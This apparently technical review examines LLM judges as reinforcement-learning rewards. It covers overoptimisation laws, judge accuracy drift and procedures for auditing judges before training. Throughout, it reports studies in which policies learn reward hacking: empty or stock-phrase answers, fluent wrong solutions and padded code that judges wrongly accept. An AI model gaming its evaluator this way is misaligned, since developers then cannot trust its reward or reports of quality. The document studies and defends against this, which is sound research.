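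These numbers may not apply to learned judges, for which the correlation could be higher or lower. Xin's judges were rule-based programs that compare a final answer with a reference, and such programs tend to fail on particular notations. The correlation between errors also varied with the notation. It was strong for answers that were square roots (0.69) or intervals (0.66), but absent for answers with units.

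The other reason is that shared prompt difficulty may explain part of the correlation, as Xin acknowledges. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of answers to half of the prompts and on 90% of answers to the other half, and its errors are independent within each prompt. Pooled over all prompts, the errors would have a correlation of 0.64.

A high correlation is also not harmful in itself, because subtracting the group mean removes any error that all the answers share equally. With accept/reject verdicts, a judge that wrongly rejects all eight answers produces no update, so the group is wasted but the policy learns nothing false. The harm comes from groups in which only some answers share an error, and the effective sample size does not measure how common those groups are.

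Plesner and colleagues' whole-group inversions also show this. Errors within an inverted group are perfectly correlated, so a group of any size has an effective sample size of 1, yet this noise did the least harm. Averaging over steps protected the policy, because a group inverted on one pass would probably be correct on the next. A judge that favours a certain kind of formatting makes the same error on every pass, so averaging over steps does not remove it.

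## Why the judge becomes less accurate as training proceeds

Developers usually measure a judge's error rates before training, on answers from the starting policy. As the experiments with built-in errors showed, training then moves the policy towards wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the measured rates no longer apply even though the judge is frozen.

### How a frozen judge's error rate can rise

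Sort a policy's wrong answers into kinds. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of them, and the judge accepts a share $f_k$ of that kind, the false-positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Freezing the judge fixes its false-positive rate $f_k$ on each type of wrong answer, but training changes each type's share $w_k$ of the wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of fluent wrong answers and 10% of garbled ones, and a fifth of the starting policy's wrong answers are fluent. The overall false-positive rate is then 26%. If training raises the fluent share to 95%, the overall rate rises to 86% with the same judge.

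A policy can improve even as the judge's false-positive rate rises. The judge in the earlier example accepted 36 of 40 right answers and 15 of 60 wrong ones. If training removed every answer that this judge rejects and kept the rest in their original proportions, 36 of the remaining 51 answers would be right, raising accuracy from 40% to 71%. The false-positive rate would rise to 100%, because the only wrong answers left would be ones the judge accepts. After that, its verdicts could not improve the policy further. Accuracy falls if training also favours the accepted wrong answers over the accepted right ones, for instance because they score slightly higher or were more common to begin with.

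*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that selection can make a judge look much better than it is, even without any training. On programming problems with unit tests, a judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16 candidates. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings overstated the correctness of its picks by 0.59 when the judge was the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and by 0.38 when it was Qwen3-8B.

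### Why the group comparison gives no warning

Subtracting the group's mean removes any error that all the answers share, so the error can't be detected from the advantages. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the same holds for a reward that combines a judge's score for a plan with a check of whether the plan works. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, their ranking depends only on the check.

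If most of the answers share an error, the comparison can penalize those that avoid it. Suppose seven of eight answers contain the same confident mistake and score 0.90, while the eighth is correct but hesitant and scores 0.88. The correct answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and each wrong one gets 0.35. The same scores would produce the same advantages if the seven were right and the eighth wrong. A developer can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone and needs other evidence about the answers.

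### Answers unlike those the judge learned from

Training can also lead the policy to write kinds of answers that were absent when the developer trained and tested the judge, so nobody has measured $f_k$ for them. This second form of distribution shift can occur even if no one has optimised the answers against the judge.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair written by older models, then tested them on pairs from newer models. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, compared with 42% to 50% for the newer ones. All nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

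Harder questions may explain part of this drop. Each pair needed a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the newer models' pairs could come only from problems they sometimes failed. A second comparison controls for this by testing old and new judges on the same pairs. On the newer models' answers, the new judges, which were trained on such answers, scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than the old ones. The new judges had a smaller disadvantage on the older models' answers, where they scored at most 3.3 points lower than the old ones and three of the nine scored higher.

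In 17 of 18 comparisons, Singh and colleagues' judges were also less accurate on questions absent from their training data than on new answers to questions they had trained on. The largest drop was 10.2 points. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions may therefore overestimate its accuracy on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even before the policy changes.

These losses are modest compared with what can happen when a policy trains on the judge's scores. The judge's errors then determine the direction in which the answers change.

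### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can follow a reward model before quality declines. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each small model's scores. Because the gold model defined quality, they could measure quality throughout each run.

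They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain is back to zero at $e \times d^*$, when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run that peaks at step 100 would have lost its whole gain by about step 270.

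Larger reward models had nearly the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta$, which made the peak higher and later. More preference data also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Random noise cannot easily explain the decline. If the small model's score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then raising $\hat X$ by one point raises the expected gold score by

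$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

Noise shrinks this gain to less than one point but never makes it negative, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. In their example, a reward model learns to favour length because longer answers were always better in its training data. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

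They also found that runs with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the score the small model gave at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and it comes from PPO, so it may not hold for GRPO.

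The curves show only the loss caused by differences between the reward model and the gold model's labels. They leave out any loss caused by labels that don't match what people want.

### How preference data limit the useful KL budget

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons in the data, $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality across answers, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If quality is normally distributed, the average gain in quality is at most

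$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound comes from a selection problem. The best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, but $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ answers. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, a larger budget cannot raise the bound and only lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors more.

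A developer can use Gao and colleagues' formula to locate the peak after fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a given reward model. The newer law predicts how the useful KL budget should grow with the amount of comparison data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this experiment can hardly distinguish the two. It does rule out much faster growth, since $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and $M$ explained 57.1%. With larger reward models, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$.

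The law has not yet been tested with policy training. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, so their experiments include none of the new kinds of answer that reinforcement learning can produce. The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. If a reward model's score always equalled the expected quality given the data, raising the average score could never lower average quality. Quality can fall only if the reward model is wrong about answers on which it has little information. The law also gives no budget for a prompted judge, because such a judge has no preference dataset of size $M$.

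### Prompted judges under GRPO

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how the false-positive rate of prompted judges changed during GRPO training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's probability of "Yes", calibrated on the starting policies' answers. Training used groups of eight answers, divided advantages by the standard deviation, and had no KL penalty.

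The experiments covered 12 policy–judge pairs using eight judges, with two to four runs per pair. To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each pair at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The false-positive rates in the table come from answers sampled during training, and the later rate is an average over steps 101 to 150. The last two columns compare the start of training with step 150 on 200 problems held out of training. The policy answered these by always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding).

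| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at the start | False-positive rate | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.555 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.265 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.359 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
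| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.161 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.218 → 0.54 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.450 → 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.539 → 0.91 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.282 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.430 → 0.99 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
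| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.268 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.547 → 0.99 | not logged | 0.61 → 0.465 |

Under the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The judge initially had a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.265, which gives a Youden's index of about 0.54. If its errors had been random, the theory behind the $J/\sigma$ result would have predicted rising accuracy. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairs. With 200 problems, the standard error of a single measurement is about 0.03, so small gains remain possible.

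The policies exploited errors that the judges already made when training began. For one problem, the untrained 0.5B policy wrote two wrong solutions, and the 3B judge accepted one with a score of 0.32. At training step 22, the policy's wrong solution to the same problem scored 0.68. Wang also checked whether the policies had simply learned the easy problems, leaving only harder ones on which the judges were less reliable. On 324 problems that both policies had failed in every initial sample, exploitation rose about as much as on the full set.

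The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in the reasoning, and they had no obvious marker. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge accepted it with a score of 0.82. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. The first mistake was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In nearly every pair, accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than rejected ones, so a length penalty would not have helped.

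Accuracy on the training answers was misleading because it rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang examined four of these pairs after 50 steps. For the larger policy under the 3B judge, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 0.23 with random sampling but by only 0.035 with greedy decoding (95% confidence interval −0.024 to 0.094). The random samples had mostly become more like the answers that greedy decoding already gave. Policies trained on correct labels showed the same early change, so this change is not a sign of exploitation.

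Those correct-label runs also help to interpret the flat accuracy. Wang kept the same training settings but rewarded answers for matching the reference. After 150 steps, the larger policy's greedy accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 0.054, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so the judges' scores were the reason it failed to improve under them. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059, so it may have failed to improve because of the training settings, but the judges' scores do seem to have caused its large losses. With correct labels it ended at 0.32 on the original 200 problems, close to its starting accuracy, compared with 0.09 under the weakest Qwen judge and 0.02 under the small OLMo judge. There were only two correct-label runs per policy.

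### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

On one account, exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, so a judge becomes easier to exploit as the policy improves. On the other, it depends on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a judge that worked for one policy should also work for a stronger one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, support the first account. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, reaching about 73%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less often with the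 correct labels. When the judge was even weaker, the policy exploited it faster.

Weakening a judge reduces both its ability and its lead over the policy, so comparing a judge with a weakened version cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Wang instead compared judge-policy pairs in which the better judge had the smaller lead. The lead is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7B judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If the lead determined how long a judge stays accurate, the 3B judge should have stayed accurate at least as long as the 7B judge.

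To measure exploitation, Wang used the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

The 3B judge reached $h = 0.5$ about 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge and levelled off 0.40 higher. A second comparison, between the 1.5B and 3B judges, gave the same pattern. Wang had chosen both comparisons before running the 3B judge.

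Across all 12 pairs of judge and policy, judges with a higher AUC tended to level off at a lower $h$. The rank correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) for AUC and −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) for the lead. The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, so these results do not establish that ability matters and the lead does not. For a given policy, the lead is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant, so both rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between policies can therefore distinguish the two explanations, and there are only two policies, however many judges are tested. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat pairs that share a judge or policy as independent.

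Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with the two direct comparisons. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between apparent and actual quality. Their study also had only two policy sizes.

Wang's data do not include a judge clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case that matters most for the first account. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). The policy exploited it about as quickly as it exploited the 1.5B Qwen judge, if not more slowly. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so their final error rates on wrong answers could not differ much.

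AUC does not capture everything about a judge either. With the larger policy, $h$ levelled off at 0.80 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.98 for Qwen3-0.6B, although the two judges had almost the same AUC. With the smaller policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Those judges gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning, and judges that reason first may behave differently.

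### Results from larger judges

A judge as large as the policy can still be exploited. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* had the same architecture as the policy, yet the scores it gave rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces fell.

DeepSeek's reward model may have missed the decline because its training prompts included no reasoning questions and it scored only the final summary of an answer, not the reasoning before it. The fall on Codeforces is weaker evidence that the answers became less helpful, because DeepSeek reports no separate measure of helpfulness for that run. Training on general prompts might have reduced programming skill even if the helpfulness scores had been perfectly accurate.

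DeepSeek confined preference rewards to the last 400 steps of the second stage because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them. DeepSeek does not report how it chose 400 steps or any results for other lengths.

A frozen judge can also stay accurate for a whole run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 GRPO steps on scores from a judge with about 26 billion parameters, built by their company. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and gave it no reference answers during training. The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key. On the policy's own answers,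 the judge's stated probability differed from the share that were right by an average of 0.074, and the judge showed no sign of growing more lenient.

The judge's relative size does not explain this success. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times as large as their policy, roughly the same ratio as for Wang's 7B judge and 0.5B policy, where the false-positive rate nearly tripled. Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment used a more capable judge, a weak KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, but it does not show which of these mattered. Their judge was less reliable on hard problems. When they trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's stated probability that an answer was right averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

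## Auditing the judge before training

The policies in Wang's experiments exploited errors that the judges already made when training began, so a developer can look for such errors before starting a run. Testing the judge alone is not enough. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a policy can exploit a systematic false acceptance only if it can reach whatever triggers it. The audit therefore covers the starting policy as well as the judge:

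1. Sample several answers from the starting policy to each of a few hundred training prompts, with the sampling settings of the planned run.
2. Score the answers with the judge, using the prompt and settings of the planned run, and label a subset by a more trustworthy method, such as an answer key, stronger tests or expert readers.
3. Compute the judge's error rates separately for each kind of answer, and for hard and easy prompts.
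4. Give the judge answers that deserve no credit, including answers without any content, and record how often it accepts them.
5. For each kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, estimate how often the starting policy writes it, and multiply the two rates.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

Errors on a rare kind of answer hardly affect a judge's accuracy on a test set. If one test answer in 1,000 has no content, a judge that accepts every such answer loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but training against that judge can then make such answers the most common kind.

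*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which this happened. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer. It kept accepting the policy's answers even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of stock phrases that normally open a solution.

Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, either punctuation or stock openings, on five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time on average and 54% in the worst case. Yet both models agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The agreement test used 500 answers that another model had written normally, so it was very unlikely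 to reveal the problem.

A more accurate judge can also be worse to train on. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first tested rule-based programs that compare a final answer with the reference. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of an unfamiliar format. Adding a small language model to recheck the rejected answers raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

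Fine-tuning the small model to check answers raised the share of correct answers it recognised on a fixed test set from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But when it served as the judge in training, the best policy scored only 55.6. After about 450 steps, the rewards jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell, because the policy had started to write single symbols and meaningless text that the judge accepted.

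Reward models that rank pairs of answers equally accurately can also differ in how often irrelevant changes reverse their rankings. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took pairs with known human preferences and changed them in ways that should not affect the choice, for example by making the worse answer longer or better formatted. Two reward models of the same size each ranked 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the changes reversed 11% of one model's correct rankings and 23% of the other's.

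### Sampling and labelling the policy's answers

An overall error rate can hide errors that are concentrated on a minority of prompts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited a judge made up of unit tests, about three for each of 250 short Python tasks. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained policy and ran a second set of about 100 tests per task on the answers that passed the first. Overall, about 15% of these answers failed the second set.

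The audit predicted where the policy would earn undeserved rewards. Tasks with more false acceptances in the audit also tended to have more during 400 steps of GRPO training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The correlations for two other model families were 0.81 and 0.70.

The audit did not predict how much harm the errors would do. Policies trained on the original tests ended 0.2 percentage points behind policies trained on the stronger tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The rate of false acceptances also stayed flat during training. The models were small and the runs were short, but the results show that a policy does not always learn to produce more of the wrong answers that earn rewards.

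Sixteen samples per prompt can be too few when the policy rarely succeeds. On one of Zhang's tasks, only four sampled answers passed, and all four were right, so the audit recorded no false acceptances. The true share of wrong answers among those that passed could still have been as high as 60%, and in training more than half of the rewarded answers to that task were wrong. Similarly, if a judge rejects all 50 labelled examples of one kind of wrong answer, its false-positive rate on that kind could still be about 6%. Labels are therefore most useful on hard prompts and on kinds of answer that the judge sometimes accepts.

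The labelled subset should include answers the judge rejected. Labels on accepted answers alone give the share of those answers that are wrong, but the false-positive rate also requires an estimate of how many wrong answers the judge rejected.

A small hand-labelled sample can expose a large error in a judge. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents comply with written policies, two annotators labelled about 200 cases that a language-model judge had checked for violations. The judge reported violations in 77% of the cases and the annotators in 20%. The judge missed only 4 of the 42 real violations, but it wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 cases that had none. Measuring only the share of real violations it caught would have made it look excellent, because that measure ignores false alarms.

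The trusted method needs checking too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that had failed the stronger tests and could confirm only 48% as wrong programs. Most of the others had failed for another reason, such as a faulty test, an invalid test input or a time limit. When a language model supplies the labels, a developer can compare a sample of them with human judgements. Huang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on 1,000 answers and found close agreement, with a kappa of 0.93. Such a comparison covers only the kinds of answer in the sample, and GPT-4o was among the judges that accepted answers with no content in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

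### Probing with answers that deserve no credit

Answers with no content are wrong for every prompt, so they need no labels. A developer can pair a few dozen of them with each prompt in the audit and count how often the judge accepts one.

An audit's result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of probe on 471 mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted only 1.2% on average, but the same model accepted 67% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues' instructions left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question lowered this judge's acceptance rate from 88% to 0% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. The instructions therefore probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A model's published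 error rate is little use to a developer who plans to use a different prompt.

Neither a larger judge nor more reasoning reliably reduces false positives. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of one model family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fewer false positives than those with 32 and 72 billion. When the judge reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues had more success with judges trained to give a verdict without written reasoning. One of these accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of probe. When they trained a policy on this judge's verdicts, the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

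Probes with real content can also test for false rejections. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, took action sequences known to be correct and altered them, some in ways known to preserve correctness and others in ways known to destroy it. A sound judge should accept the first group and reject the second. The paper's own training experiments showed the need for such tests, because an agent had learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model doing part of the judging.

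### Exposure

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and the probes do not show which one a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues found that the small model they later fine-tuned already accepted many contentless answers in its original form, yet their policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the answer depends on exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $\hat p$ of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern at a rate $f$, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

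$$E = N\,\hat p\, f$$

If each step samples 256 answers, 2% of them contain the pattern, and the judge accepts 61% of those, then training rewards $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1$ exploits per step. Lyu and colleagues report exposure per step in this way.

An experiment tested the idea using GRPO on mathematics problems with integer answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the judges saw the reference answer. The experiment covered 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges, nearly all of which had no content or merely asserted that the answer was correct. The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03.

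Lyu and colleagues therefore made the patterns more common. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with examples of the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. They did this to produce three starting policies, giving each pattern a different dose in each one: 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. This separated the policy's habits from the judge's flaws, because a pattern's dose did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

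The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four runs paired four of the judges with each starting policy on both hard and easy prompts. Nine runs tested the other three judges on hard prompts, and three control runs used a policy without added patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

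Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how well four measurements taken before training predicted it. The AUC column shows how well each measurement separates exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measurement before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
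| Frequency in the starting policy alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate separates exploited from unexploited patterns nearly as well as exposure does, but it is much worse for finding the pattern that the policy exploits first. In 5 of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. Lyu and colleagues predicted that less accurate judges would be exploited more, but the AUC for accuracy was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. This result comes from four judges that were all between 93% and 99% accurate, so it is not evidence that accuracy is harmful.

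Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies on hard prompts against the fine-tuned judge and against the original model it was tuned from. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. All three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original.

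#### Reading an exposure score

In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The pattern in the worked example has an exposure of 3.1. With the same judge and batch size, its exposure would fall below 1.92 if it appeared in fewer than about 1.2% of answers.

The threshold of 1.92 is specific to these settings. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. On Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve, exploitation starts at about step 87 for an exposure of 3.1. If the curve held beyond 300 steps, exploitation of a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would start at around step 575, so a longer run could have a lower threshold.

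A high exposure was harmless on easy prompts, where patterns with values up to 9.4 were never exploited. The hard prompts were problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones were problems it had solved five to seven times. On hard prompts an accepted exploit is often one of few accepted answers in its group and so gets a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues include this effect in a second score:

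$$\hat p\,\frac{f-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. For the pattern with $f = 0.61$, the fraction is about 0.98 if the judge accepts 21% of answers, as was typical on hard prompts. If the judge accepts 64%, as was typical on easy prompts, the fraction is −0.06, so training would slightly discourage the pattern. This score raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

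#### Tests of the prediction

In the main runs, the added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In all six experiments, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, and did so within the predicted range of steps.

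They also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted none of them. Blocking the top pattern on the list therefore gives little protection if others with high exposure remain.

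Exposure predicts only the first pattern the policy adopts. In six runs the policy later adopted a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average score is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still become more common. After exploitation has started, the false-positive rate therefore predicts the next pattern better than exposure does.

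#### Limits of the evidence

All of these results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with patterns added by fine-tuning, on mathematics problems with integer answers. The 33 main runs with added patterns started from only three policies. Sampling can rule out a listed pattern fairly well. If the pattern is absent from 4,000 answers, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 in a batch of 256. But the method gives no forecast for a pattern that nobody has listed.

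That gap matters because no list of contentless answers would have included the fluent but mistaken solutions that Wang's judges accepted. The labelled sample of ordinary answers offers the best chance of finding such errors before training. A developer can group the wrong answers that the judge accepted by type and estimate the exposure for each type, although nobody has tested whether exposure predicts exploitation for such errors.

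### Rankings, ties and repeatability

Since GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, the audit should also measure how well the judge orders them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use the selection error, which is how often the judge prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counted as half. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain access-control decisions. A program can compute exactly which facts determined each decision, so they could build judges with known flaws and track the true score of every answer.

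The policy started at a true score of 0.731, and 150 training steps with an exact judge raised the score to an average of 0.871. A judge with an outdated copy of the access rules scored answers about 0.3 too low by the end of training but ranked them nearly correctly, and policies trained on it still reached 0.875 and 0.840. Another judge did not penalise irrelevant reasons and had a selection error of 0.208. Policies trained on it learned to cite almost everything, and their true scores fell to 0.667 and 0.639.

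At the same selection error, judges that scored answers too generously did more damage than judges that scored them too harshly. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the work with different software and models, but the amount of damage differed. They recommend a judge that errs on the strict side when a developer has to choose. They also trained with one language-model judge, which had a selection error of 0.090 and did no measurable harm, but they ran this test only once.

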